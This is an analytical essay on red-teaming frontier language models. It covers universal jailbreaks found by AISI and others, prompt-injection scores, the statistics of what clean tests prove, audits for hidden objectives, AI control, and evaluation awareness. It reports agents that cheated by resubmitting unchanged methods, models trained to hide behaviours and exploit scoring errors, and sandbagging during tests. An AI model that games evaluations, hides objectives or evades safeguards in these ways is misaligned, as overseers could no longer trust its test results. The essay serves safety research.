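The two results don't show that the defence got worse. The participants, rules and model all differed, and some of the prototype's strength may have come from refusing too much.

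AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and again found universal jailbreaks. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, Anthropic responded by changing the architecture of its safeguards as well as adjusting particular filters. This is better than patching individual prompts, because a new architecture may also stop attacks that nobody has reported.

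### Mixed results in 2026

AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol are less encouraging than the 40-fold figure. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

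These hours can't be compared directly with the seven hours in the 2025 report, because the subject was hacking instead of biology and AISI had help that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI showed AISI the exact wording of its policy, the reasoning of the model that checks for violations and, in real time, what the filters flagged.

Attackers without this help did much worse against the same model. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four companies' flagship models with 1,500 prepared jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

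The same collection was very effective against the other two models. Of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, 63 were universal for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 that experts assembled, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues estimate that a random search would cost about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, so the zeros for the first two models are little evidence of how those models would hold up against a determined specialist. But the companies that made them had clearly dealt with a large class of well-known attacks that xAI and Google had not.

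OpenAI's scores show similar progress across its models in resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads during a task. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Known prompt-injection attacks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through connected services | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Through search and function calls | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | not given | 0.910 |

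OpenAI already knew about these attacks, so repeated repair should handle them best. Other scores in the same OpenAI document barely moved or got worse. Without the surrounding filters, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted long, adaptive jailbreak conversations about as well as GPT-5.5. On a set of severe biological requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 4.2% to 5.7%, while wrongful refusals of harmless biology questions fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. OpenAI had trained the model to improve both, and apparently gained much more on wrongful refusals than it lost on unsafe answers.

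OpenAI relies on its other safeguards to catch what the model lets through. In a separate test, its monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the dangerous biological material. If the model missed 5.7% of severe requests and the monitor independently missed 5.2%, about 0.3% would get past both (0.057 × 0.052). OpenAI trains the two separately to make their mistakes less alike, but a cleverly phrased request that gets past one may well get past the other, in which case the true figure would be higher.

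### Automating the repair

Staff time limits how many faults a developer can fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could take over this work. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), compliance with jailbreaks, and invented facts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to behave better.

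An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once an automated monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

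A model that goes from 60% to 80% on an honesty test has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Each fault had three to five such tests, and the agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and none on another would therefore score zero, whereas one that closed 40% on every test would score 40%. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

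The top-ranked method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in two single runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Twenty-eight human researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the people got one attempt each and the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

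The experiment most relevant to frontier models was also the most preliminary. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours making training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% may be inflated, because Sonnet had been optimising against this audit.

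Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, and excluded those attempts. They warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might do more damage.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that honest mistakes could also leave a developer confident in an unsafe model, because automated alignment research could look compelling and still contain systematic errors that neither the people nor the agents notice. This objection is weaker for the ten repairs, where separate tests could show whether a method worked, but strong for automated research that has no such test. Chen and colleagues agree that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. Somebody still has to discover the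 fault, so easier repair makes good red-teaming more valuable.

### A repair can miss the reported attack's relatives

The simplest fix is to block the exact prompt a tester reported. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have already blocked widely shared prompts, so they rewrote most of them, keeping only the underlying idea. Their 67 building blocks can form more than 100 million different jailbreaks.

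Rough arithmetic shows that how far each repair generalises matters much more than how quickly the developer makes it. If 6.3% of those 100 million jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5, as in the random sample, there would be about 6.3 million universal ones. Blocking them one at a time would be hopeless. If each repair instead blocked a tenth of the remaining jailbreaks, the developer would need about 149 rounds to get below one remaining jailbreak. If each repair blocked half, the developer would need 23.

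xAI's recent record shows a repair that worked in one area. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as its predecessor or more. The automated repair study points the same way, since agents that trained a model against only one benchmark got no improvement that carried over to other tests.

Developers reply that they no longer depend on patching individual prompts. FAR.AI itself recommends screening a model's input, reasoning and output separately, so that an attack that gets past one defence still faces another. OpenAI concedes that universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and says it wants to make them hard to find. It adds that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and claims that the effort required rises exponentially if the attacker needs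 a new jailbreak for each one.

That last claim depends largely on whether OpenAI detects failed attempts and closes the account. If each of 50 exchanges has a 90% chance of getting through and a single failure ends the attack, the attacker succeeds about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). If the attacker can retry each failed exchange, completing all 50 takes about 56 attempts on average, which is hardly a deterrent. A universal jailbreak removes most of the difficulty in either case, which is why OpenAI gives these attacks priority.

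### Attackers adapt to the defence

A developer normally tests a new defence against existing attacks. Attackers then study the defence and design new attacks to get past it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

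In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*). This makes the measure of expert hours harder to interpret, because a computer can now do some of the searching. Davies says that his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress, and that "we're a long way from cracking it".

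The obvious remedy is to let skilled attackers adapt their methods before the model's release. OpenAI gave AISI and four private red-teaming organisations an unusually detailed view of GPT-5.6's safeguards for this purpose. It also trained GPT-Red, a model that keeps developing new strategies for attacking its target, and it runs automated red-teaming continuously after release. Real attackers also face some disadvantages, because they have to experiment on a live service, where many failed attempts from one account look suspicious.

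OpenAI's approach is much better than testing against last year's attacks, and the results partly support it. OpenAI says all the private testers' findings were "mitigated before launch". But AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in its latest round, so there were still faults to find when the model went on sale.

### Outsiders often can't check the repair

Software companies have long taken bug reports from strangers. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and gives it time to prepare a patch before publishing. Companies with bug bounties pay for these reports. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far these methods apply to AI safeguards (AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*). In its 2026 tests, FAR.AI similarly sent the full transcripts privately to the companies whose models had failed.

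Fixing red-team findings works well for the ordinary software around a model. CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, in certain conditions, let an attacker take control of a user's session and impersonate the user. CAISI's exploit combined conventional security flaws with an attack on the model, and it succeeded about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to Burges Salmon.

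A jailbreak is harder to fix this way because a language model has no faulty lines of code to rewrite. The developer can at most show that the tested attacks now fail. How convincing that is depends on what the developer tested and how much it publishes.

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two generations of Claude, and the models at DEF CON. All six revealed harmful or risky behaviour that other methods seemed to have missed, which is a good argument for red-teaming. But for models that were available to the public, the developers often didn't specify what they had done in response, and they had no common standard for reporting whether it had worked, so readers often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problem.

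None of the six exercises ended with a decision not to release the model. One reason, Feffer and colleagues suggest, is that a company's own testers have conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release, while outside testers may be more willing to recommend it but often lack the power to enforce it. The lack of blocked releases is also consistent with Majumdar and colleagues' complaint that red teams are brought in only when the model is finished.

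These exercises all date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since disclosed more. OpenAI, for example, reports that the success rate of its own best jailbreak fell from 10% to 0%, the kind of before-and-after result that Feffer and colleagues could rarely find. But OpenAI gives no such figures for the attacks that AISI and the private testers reported.

Developers answer that a detailed description of a repair also helps people trying to get around it. OpenAI keeps a longer internal report on its safeguards and omits from the public version anything that might help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the prompts, but not everything else. Feffer and colleagues ask companies to disclose what the exercise cost and which important risks the testers didn't examine. Publishing the attack's success rate before and after the repair would reveal about as little to attackers. If even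 that is too sensitive, an outside tester could repeat the attack and publish only whether it still works.

### Nobody can recall an open model

Fixing red-team findings after release works only if the developer can still change the model people are using. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their main models on servers they control, so they can apply a new filter for every user at once. Other developers release the weights, the model's trained parameters, for anyone to download and run. AISI found that people can cheaply remove the trained refusals from such a model and switch off any filters that come with it. If red-teamers discover a dangerous ability after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who has downloaded the original can keep using it.

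Developers of open models can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain material from its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* that this filtering was effective and selective for models that work with proteins, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. Filtering may therefore only delay a malicious user who has the right data and some skill.

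Another reply is that open models lag behind the best closed ones, which gives some warning of what open models will be able to do, but this lag is shrinking. In 2026, AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. What red-teamers learn from a closed model during the lag could help the developer of an open model decide what to leave out, but only before the developer publishes the weights.

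Open weights do help research into repairs. Chen and colleagues could retrain small models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 (both released in 2024), because the developers had published the weights. Anyone else with a suitable chip can try to improve on their results. But a repaired version of either model would reach only the people who chose to download it.

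## What does a red-team test that finds nothing prove?

Some of the best red-teaming results come from tests that find no failures. After OpenAI's repairs, its best jailbreak no longer got GPT-5.6 Sol to solve any of the hacking tasks, and FAR.AI's collection contained no universal jailbreak for that model. Results like these could mean that a model never fails in a certain way, or that it fails too rarely for the testers to have seen it.

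### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually draw the line at the failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1% after 300 clean trials and about 0.1% after 3,000. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the model is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before testing, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

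In FAR.AI's test, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found none that was universal. Up to 0.3% of the 100 million or more jailbreaks they could have assembled might still be universal for that model, and 0.3% would be at least 300,000.

### A billion uses a day

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. At that rate, a model used a billion times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, testers would need three billion clean trials, equal to three days of the model's traffic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that deployed models process billions of queries daily, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands.

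Generating three million attacks would now take about seven weeks at the pace of Dreadnode's agent. Judging the answers is harder. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, somebody would have to check 3,000 false alarms. The upper bound on the failure rate would also double if the judge missed half of the real failures.

Testers need far fewer trials when only a small part of the traffic is dangerous and they can test that part directly. If one use in 100,000 is a request for help with a weapon, a billion uses a day include 10,000 such requests. Testers who send the model 3,000 such requests and see no failures can put the upper bound on its failure rate for them at 0.1%, or about ten failures a day. Ten might still be far too many, but reaching that bound took 3,000 trials instead of hundreds of millions.

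### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

We can't tell from an upper bound how confident to be that a model is safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) addresses this with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its mathematics, which Kaur does not claim is new, is easy to check.

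Call the harm rate of an unsafe model p_u and that of an acceptably safe one p_s. For n prompts without a harmful answer,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − p_s)]^n

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio closer to zero is stronger evidence of safety.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the popular benchmark AdvBench. If the unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and the safe one to one in 2,000, the ratio of their chances of giving no harmful answers is (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)^520, or about 0.77. Someone who thought before the test that the model was 50% likely to be unsafe should still think it 44% likely after a clean result. With harm rates ten times higher, at 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and a clean result lowers the 50% to 7%.

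The number of clean prompts needed therefore depends mostly on how rare the harm is. In this table, based on Kaur's, the safe model always has half the unsafe model's harm rate.

| What the clean result achieves | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leaves an unsafe model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
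| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 299 in the first column is the exact figure that the rule of three approximates as 300. Of eight widely used test suites that Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 prompts, enough for a harm rate of one in 100. The largest has 2,100, too few to meet the same standard for a rate of one in 1,000.

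The right row depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model was unsafe were even before the test, the developer should want the hundredfold reduction in the bottom row.

For sufficiently rare harms, a test would need more prompts than anyone can run, and Kaur puts the practical limit at 100,000 independent prompts. The likelihood ratio for rare harms is approximately e^(−n × (p_u − p_s)), so a clean result halves the odds that the model is unsafe only if n × (p_u − p_s) is at least ln 2, or 0.69. With n = 100,000 and p_s at half of p_u, this requires p_u to be at least 1.4 in 100,000. For any rarer harm, even a perfect result on all 100,000 prompts won't halve the odds. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift belief on a given budget, and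 wants developers to rely on other kinds of evidence for harms this rare. Kaur does not claim to know which harms these are, because nobody has good measurements of how often models fail at, say, refusing help with biological weapons.

The assumption that a safe model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one is fairly arbitrary, but a clean result on the small benchmark is weak evidence under other assumptions too. If the safe model never failed, the 0.77 would become 0.59 (0.999^520), and the boundary would fall from 1.4 to 0.7 in 100,000. If the safe model had more than half the unsafe model's harm rate, a clean result would be even weaker evidence.

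By the same formula, finding exactly one failure can be evidence that the model is the safe one. With 520 prompts and harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the unsafe model should fail about five times and the safe one two or three times, so a single failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about seven. If the harm rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, a single failure raises those odds by about half. In both cases, a failure that others can reproduce shows that the model can produce the harmful answer, however many other trials are clean.

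### Are the trials independent and realistic?

Test prompts are rarely independent. Benchmark writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. Statisticians correct for this with the "design effect":

effective number of prompts = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between the answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result would rise from 0.6% to about 2%. The correction is approximate, but ignoring the correlation makes a clean result look stronger than it is.

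Published results seldom let readers make this correction. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic said the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal to four of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and about half the responses to one of the four prompts were bad. The report gives the share of prompts that went wrong but not the share of responses that did, which is the rate users would experience. In a preliminary review of nine reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

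The test prompts may also differ from those the model will receive after release, so in the extreme case a model could pass every test prompt and fail nearly every real one. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 messages from chatbot users, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' messages.

That comparison is only a limited criticism of red-teaming, because attacks are supposed to differ from ordinary messages. Testers don't need a representative sample of real attacks if they have good reason to believe theirs are harder to resist than anything an attacker will try. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that they could use to check this, and thinks that building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

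### Learning from near misses

Counting only failures doesn't distinguish a model that would comply with a request once in 100 tries from one that would comply once in a billion, if both refused when tested. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate how likely each query is to produce the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They use the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with far more queries than anyone has tested.

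The forecast relies on a regularity in the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues expect that

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

and they estimate the constants c and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. This form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

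In an invented example, the best of 100 prompts works once in a million tries, and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The power of ten has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The best of 10,000 prompts should then work about once in 460 tries, the best of 100,000 once in 60, and the best of a million once in 15. A developer could predict this after 1,000 prompts, even if every one had failed when tried once.

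Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. An error of up to a factor of ten is large, but a count of zero failures gives no forecast.

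The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. With these they gave it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it would do in a real job.

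This only partly solves the problem of scale. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They expect the method to extend that far, but nobody can easily check. They also assume that later queries resemble the tested ones, while a real attacker learns from each refusal. The models they tested were 2024 versions of Claude. Kaur's boundary also still holds, since it applies to tests that record only pass or fail. Kaur suggests more sensitive scoring as a way past it.

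### A useful attack works on unsafe models and fails on safe ones

Testers can also get more out of each trial by choosing a better attack. Let q_1 be the probability that the attack succeeds if the model is unsafe, and q_0 the probability that it succeeds if the model is safe. The likelihood ratio of a failed attack is (1 − q_1) ÷ (1 − q_0). Kaur measures the resulting evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe:

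evidence from one failed attack = log₂[(1 − q_0) ÷ (1 − q_1)]

If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. That is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 3.17 bits, of evidence. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide as much evidence, if unsafe models respond harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and safe models to one in 2,000.

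If the attack instead succeeds against 90% of both, the formula gives log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.1), which is zero. Suppose testers trick models into writing confident instructions for a weapon and count every set of instructions as a success, correct or not. The trick would work as often on models without knowledge of weapons as on models with it. Even with a 90% success rate, the testers would learn nothing from a failed attack about whether the model was dangerous. A high attack success rate is therefore worthless as evidence unless the testers also know how often the attack succeeds against safe models.

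Kaur made up the 90% and 10% to illustrate the formula, and real values are hard to get. To estimate q_1, testers have to run the attack on a model they know to be unsafe, called a positive control. Developers often build such models, according to Kaur, but hardly ever publish the results of the attack on them. Estimating q_0 is harder still, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe.

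FAR.AI's study had something close to a positive control, because the same collection of prepared attacks easily exposed weaknesses in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This makes the finding that none worked on GPT-5.6 Sol more convincing, but only for similar prepared attacks.

Testers who adapt their attacks also have to count trials differently. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. For a second independent trial, someone else has to start again without knowing what the first expert learned. Counting each message as a trial would multiply the apparent evidence by 100, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method.

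### When attack success rates are comparable

A developer may claim only that a new model is safer than the last, because fewer attacks succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such comparisons. The two attack success rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

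They found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods clearly violated the first condition. On one of Meta's Llama 2 models, the new method succeeded 89% of the time and the established one 31%. But the researchers who ran the comparison had generated 392 answers per request with the new method and kept the most promising, while they generated only one per request with the established method. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

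Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 plain requests, 50 times each, with its randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but a clever jailbreak clearly ought to beat repetition by more than five percentage points.

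A score of 0% can mislead in the same way. A model that complies with each harmful request once in 2,000 tries will probably score 0% on a test of 50 requests with one try each. With 100 tries each, it should comply at least once with about 5% of the requests. A developer that used the short test for a new model and the long one for an old model would find an improvement even if both models complied at the same rate.

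Two models can take the same test and still be compared inaccurately. Suppose that each gives a harmful answer half the time, and that an automated judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so it reports an attack success rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. The second model appears much less safe, even though the two are equally safe. Earlier researchers noticed a similar problem with Claude 2.1, whose way of declining some requests led their judges to mark safe answers as harmful.

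Sometimes the requests used in a test don't clearly break the rules they are meant to break. The 160 plain requests came from a published collection of prompts that supposedly violated AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model answered it. They don't object to red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible.

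### Could a test show that a model has no hidden objective?

More trials would not help if an unsafe model behaved exactly like a safe one whenever it was tested. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base their argument on this possibility in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model might have a hidden objective, meaning a goal that its developers never intended and that it conceals. If it does so throughout the test, its results will match those of a model without one. In Kaur's terms, q_1 equals q_0, so each clean trial provides zero bits of information. Models do sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them, so the possibility is not purely hypothetical.

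Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a model has a certain ability and for measuring bias or robustness within specified limits, which testers can observe directly. They consider the tests insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objectives, does not deceive, or lacks the early signs of escaping human control. They also consider them insufficient for showing that a model's catastrophic abilities are limited, since a model that can do something dangerous may fail to do it for the testers.

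They call the resulting mismatch the "audit gap". For each law or guideline, they compare the access outside testers would need to check its safety claims with the access testers can currently get. The levels of access range from ordinary use of the model to full access to its parameters and training data. Each of the seven texts they examined most closely had at least one claim that testers could not check with the access available. They admit that assigning access levels takes judgement, and they read only some of the laws in the original.

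The argument is weakest where it assumes that concealment succeeds. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI agent could identify hidden behaviours in 56 versions of an open model. Each version was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and to deny it when asked. The agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time using ordinary conversation, and more than half the time using the best tools, which had another model write many varied prompts.

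One of these models excessively praised researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent would probably not have discovered this by chatting with the model. But when a tool had the model write messages as a user, some of the messages began by claiming that the user worked at Anthropic. The agent sent these messages back to the model, got effusive answers, and worked out what triggered the praise.

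If an audit exposes half of all models with a hidden objective and never flags a model without one, a clean audit halves the odds that a model has a hidden objective. That is one bit of evidence, which is modest. But the agent in this study could name up to ten suspected behaviours, and every model it tested had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would wrongly flag a model without one. The full paper, *AuditBench* (2026), acknowledges that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if, over the next two or three years, testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

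Another reply is that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also accept statistical evidence from tests. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. Their answer is good for hidden objectives but weaker for the ordinary failures of language models, which are numerous enough for testers to study statistically.

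### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to let outside testers examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In the pilot they propose, a developer makes a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons, and supports it in three ways besides the usual refusal rates:

- a linear probe, which is a simple formula that predicts from the numbers inside the model whether a prompt asks for such help
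- activation patching, in which researchers replace some of those internal numbers and see whether the refusals stop
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that this training produced the mechanism behind the refusals

An outside tester would repeat all three on secure hardware without being able to copy the model. An independent body would set minimum standards beforehand, and the tester would publish the result even if the developer's claims failed. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and small-scale patching are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet feasible for the largest models.

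Their best evidence for probes is a 2025 study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. If those figures held for the model under test, a clean reading on a suspicious response would be more than four bits of evidence that the response was honest. The same probe would be less useful for monitoring ordinary traffic. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, then in a million responses the probe would flag nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones.

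Other attempts to find hidden behaviour from the inside have gone less well. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their agent tools for reading a model's internals. These sometimes helped a great deal. One raised the success rate from 0% to 88% for a model that subtly argued against regulating AI, but on average they did worse than the tools that only wrote better prompts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether such tools help an agent predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that just read the conversation. Earlier methods that compare a model before and after further training failed to isolate the unusual behaviour that auditors look for, according to *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which proposes two new methods.

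Seth and Sankarapu also cite Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which four teams investigated a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. For instance, the model would put chocolate in an omelette recipe because it had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Three teams found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the training data, did not.

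The training data seems to have mattered more to this result than tools that read a model's internals, though Seth and Sankarapu take it as a success for those tools. The fastest team used such a tool to find the revealing documents, but Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same phrase worked equally well. The tool still had an advantage in some cases, such as tracing the chocolate back to what the model had learned about scoring. Anthropic concluded that the exercise didn't show whether these methods help in real audits, and advised against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

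Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their plan is that it could replace one kind of weak evidence with another. A probe can give the right readings without detecting what drives the model's behaviour, and a developer could train a model to look good on probes. They hope three different kinds of evidence will be harder to fake than one. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims.

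The pilot also seems to leave out the claims that motivated it, such as "this model has no hidden objective". It covers only claims that testers can check on a set of prompts, such as whether the model refuses to help with weapons, and behavioural tests already provide some evidence on those. The pilot could give testers useful practice with internal evidence, but a good result would leave the hardest part of the audit gap open.

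Some researchers propose to limit and monitor what a model can do, so that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it had a hidden objective. This approach, which they call AI control, makes it less important to know whether the model has one. Seth and Sankarapu reply that it limits the risk only while the restrictions hold, and doesn't establish anything about the model itself. That is true, but a developer deciding whether to give a model access to its servers may care more about whether the restrictions will hold. Testers can investigate that by having a red team act as a model trying to get around the restrictions.

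## Can a test be trusted when the model recognises it?

To hide a fault only during tests, a model has to tell a test from ordinary use, and frontier models have become good at that. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, though the term doesn't imply consciousness. They mostly measure it by counting how often a model mentions, in the reasoning it writes while working, that the situation looks like a test.

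Recognising a test doesn't spoil the result unless the model then acts differently. A model that behaves better than it would with real users looks safer than it is, although one that guesses wrongly what the testers want can look less safe. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes a model look less capable, so its developer may release a model with a dangerous ability and weak safeguards. Cheating, or getting a result by a method the rules forbid, usually makes a model look more capable. A model can cheat without knowing it is being tested, and it can sandbag because a person told it to, so both could happen even in a perfectly realistic test.

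### How well models recognise tests

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement, from 2025, of how well models recognise tests. Researchers from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the MATS research programme collected 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked nine models to tell them apart. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect answer scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83. For transcripts of agents using tools, it scored 0.95, close to the human score of 0.996. All the models answered "test" too often.

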